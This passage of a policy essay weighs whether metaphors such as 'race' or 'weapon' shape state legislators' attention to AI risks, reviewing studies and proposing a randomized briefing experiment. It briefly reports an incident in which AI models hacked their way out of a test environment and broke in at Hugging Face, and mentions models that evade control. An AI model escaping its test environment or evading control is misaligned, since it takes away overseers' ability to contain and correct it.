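In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg list four kinds of information that earlier work identified as drawing politicians' attention: public concern about a problem, attention to it from rival parties, news stories and statistics. A metaphor is a way of presenting information, so it could add to the effect of any of these, but a good test of whether metaphors matter would have to rule them out first.

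Lobbyists' arguments probably have less effect than people assume. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave expert information to legislators in two states. The information had no detectable effect on legislators' public positions, but the same information did have an effect when a legislative staffer provided it. Legislators seem to be wary of lobbyists, and would presumably be wary of their metaphors too.

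Companies have other means of influence, such as helping to write bills, as the bail insurers did, or supplying most of a committee's witnesses. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi said that states were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" because the largest companies saw it as a chance for profit. He said concerns about its wider social effects had "been pushed to the side". This is informed opinion rather than measurement, but if he is right, the companies' influence would explain why state committees didn't discuss misalignment, even if the comparison of AI to electricity had no effect.

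Voters' worries explain why legislators feel they must do something about AI better than they explain which risks legislators work on. In a survey of American voters published in the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, 36% called AI a big threat and another 35% called it concerning, while only 8% found it exciting. A senator could respond to this general dislike by working on misalignment, deepfakes or electricity bills.

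Incidents and other events do explain the direction of legislators' attention. *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, from the University of Helsinki, sorted British parliamentary speeches about AI into topics. Speeches from 2015 to July 2022 were mostly about health care, data protection, Brexit and industry. A topic about risk appeared only in a second batch, from December 2022 to April 2024, and its timing matched the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the second batch came only from debates with AI in the title, where speakers have more time to discuss risk, and ChatGPT came out just before the batch began. But an earlier jump in the number of speeches, in 2018, also coincided with an event, the debate on a House of Lords report about AI.

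In the United States, the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had more effect within weeks than years of warnings. The effect of such incidents is hard to separate from the effect of more capable models, because a weaker model could not have caused the break-in. In 2021, a state legislator who worried about AI with its own goals could point mainly to thought experiments and small laboratory examples. By the summer of 2026, models were good enough at hacking to get out of a test environment, and the same legislator could point to a news story.

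### Cause or justification

This evidence suggests that metaphors are not the main reason legislators attend to a risk. The creature metaphor is the clearest example. The European Parliament invoked Frankenstein's monster in 2017 but left loss of control aside, while California later legislated on loss of control without mentioning a monster. The image was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to draw attention to misalignment, and the difference by September 2026 was the incidents.

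Other metaphors have also been only loosely connected to policy. Altman accepted talk of a race both when he wanted licences and when he opposed them. Most of the senators in Leach's study who thought AI could not be stopped still wanted regulation. In Idaho, the supporters kept their position but changed their argument when the first one failed.

Legislators could still interpret the Hugging Face break-in as a defective product, an escape or a crime. A defect calls for better testing, an escape for containment and a crime for prosecution. Metaphors might well have their effect at this point, after an event has attracted attention and before anyone has drafted a bill. The proposals of September 2026 ranged from government testing to a kill switch to a ban on superintelligence, but the sponsors' earlier politics, such as Sanders's long campaign against oligarchs, explain that range at least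 as well as their metaphors do.

A metaphor can also play different roles for speakers and listeners. A company that opposes licensing may call AI a race to justify a position it already holds, but for a new committee member who has never thought about licensing, the metaphor may be one of the first things they learn about the subject. So proof that a speaker chose a metaphor for strategic reasons doesn't rule out an effect on listeners. It doesn't establish one either, since people often spend money on persuasion that fails.

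The most defensible view is that speakers mainly choose metaphors to fit their positions, and that those metaphors may modestly affect what some undecided listeners look into. A fair amount of evidence supports the first claim. The second rests on the small experiments with the public and on the finding that legislators open emails with stories in them. No study has shown that a metaphor changed a legislator's vote on AI.

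### An experiment that could isolate a metaphor

A better test is feasible, because political scientists already run experiments on legislators who are considering real bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Adam Zelizer randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he described briefing about 75 legislators while working for a caucus in a southern state legislature. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had heard about a bill with those of legislators who hadn't.

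A legislature's own research staff could write a one-page briefing on a pending bill about frontier AI models. Staff would be better authors than a lobbyist or a think tank, because legislators in *Limits of Lobbying* responded to staff. The briefing would have four versions with the same facts, arguments and length. One would call AI development a race, one would compare AI to a weapon, one would compare it to an employee who works around the boss's instructions, and one would use no metaphor.

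The plain version would need the most care. The researchers would have to test all four versions on other people first and adjust them until readers found them equally alarming, vivid and credible. They should also check that readers draw the expected conclusions, for example that delay is harmful when AI is described as a "race".

The researchers could first measure attention by letting each legislator request one further briefing at the end of the page, on models that evade control, criminal use of AI, the market power of AI companies, or permits for data centres. If fewer legislators chose the briefing on models that evade control after reading the race version than after reading the plain version, that would be direct evidence that the metaphor draws attention away from misalignment. The researchers could then follow the same legislators for a year, recording their hearing questions,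 amendments, bill sponsorships and votes. People coding these records should not know which version each legislator had read.

The main difficulty would be recruiting enough participants. By the usual standards, detecting a gap of 8 percentage points, like the one in the two-option crime test, takes about 600 people for each version, or 2,400 in all. That is about a third of all state legislators in the United States, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Detecting a gap of 18 points, like the one in the experiment on what people chose to investigate, would take only about 100 for each version, so attention is more practical to study.

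Legislators also talk to one another, so someone who read the plain version might hear the race metaphor from a colleague. Giving every member of a committee the same version would reduce this problem, but the researchers would then be comparing committees instead of people and would need many committees. Random assignment would still address the rival explanations, because party, donors, voters' worries and the latest incident would affect all four groups about equally. A consistent difference between the groups would therefore have to come from the wording.
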